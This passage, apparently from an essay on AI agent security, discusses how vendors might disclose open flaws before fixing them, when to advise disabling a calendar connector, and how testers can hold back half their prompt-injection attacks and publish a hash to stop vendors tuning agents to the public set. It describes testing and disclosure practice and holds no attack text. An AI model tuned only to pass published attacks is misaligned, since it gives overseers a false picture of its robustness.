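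A vendor can disclose that a flaw exists without publishing the exploit. Immunefi, a bounty platform, makes researchers wait until a fix is confirmed before publishing a full report, but lets them reveal the severity of a paid report in the meantime. An agent vendor could similarly use its status statement to give the number and severity of its open flaws, the affected versions and any setting that reduces the danger.

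Before a flaw is fixed, even advice to switch off the calendar connector can help attackers by showing them where to look. Vendors should usually give that advice anyway if it would protect users, who would otherwise remain exposed without knowing it. If users can do nothing until the fix arrives, the vendor has a stronger reason to publish only the severity and the date when it will release the rest. That reason no longer holds once attackers are exploiting the flaw, and EU law may then require the vendor to warn its users.

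Prompt injection tests raise a different problem, because a vendor can train its agent to resist the exact attacks it has published. Testers can keep half of their attacks private and reuse them on later versions. To prove they haven't swapped in easier ones, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the private attacks, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When they release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.
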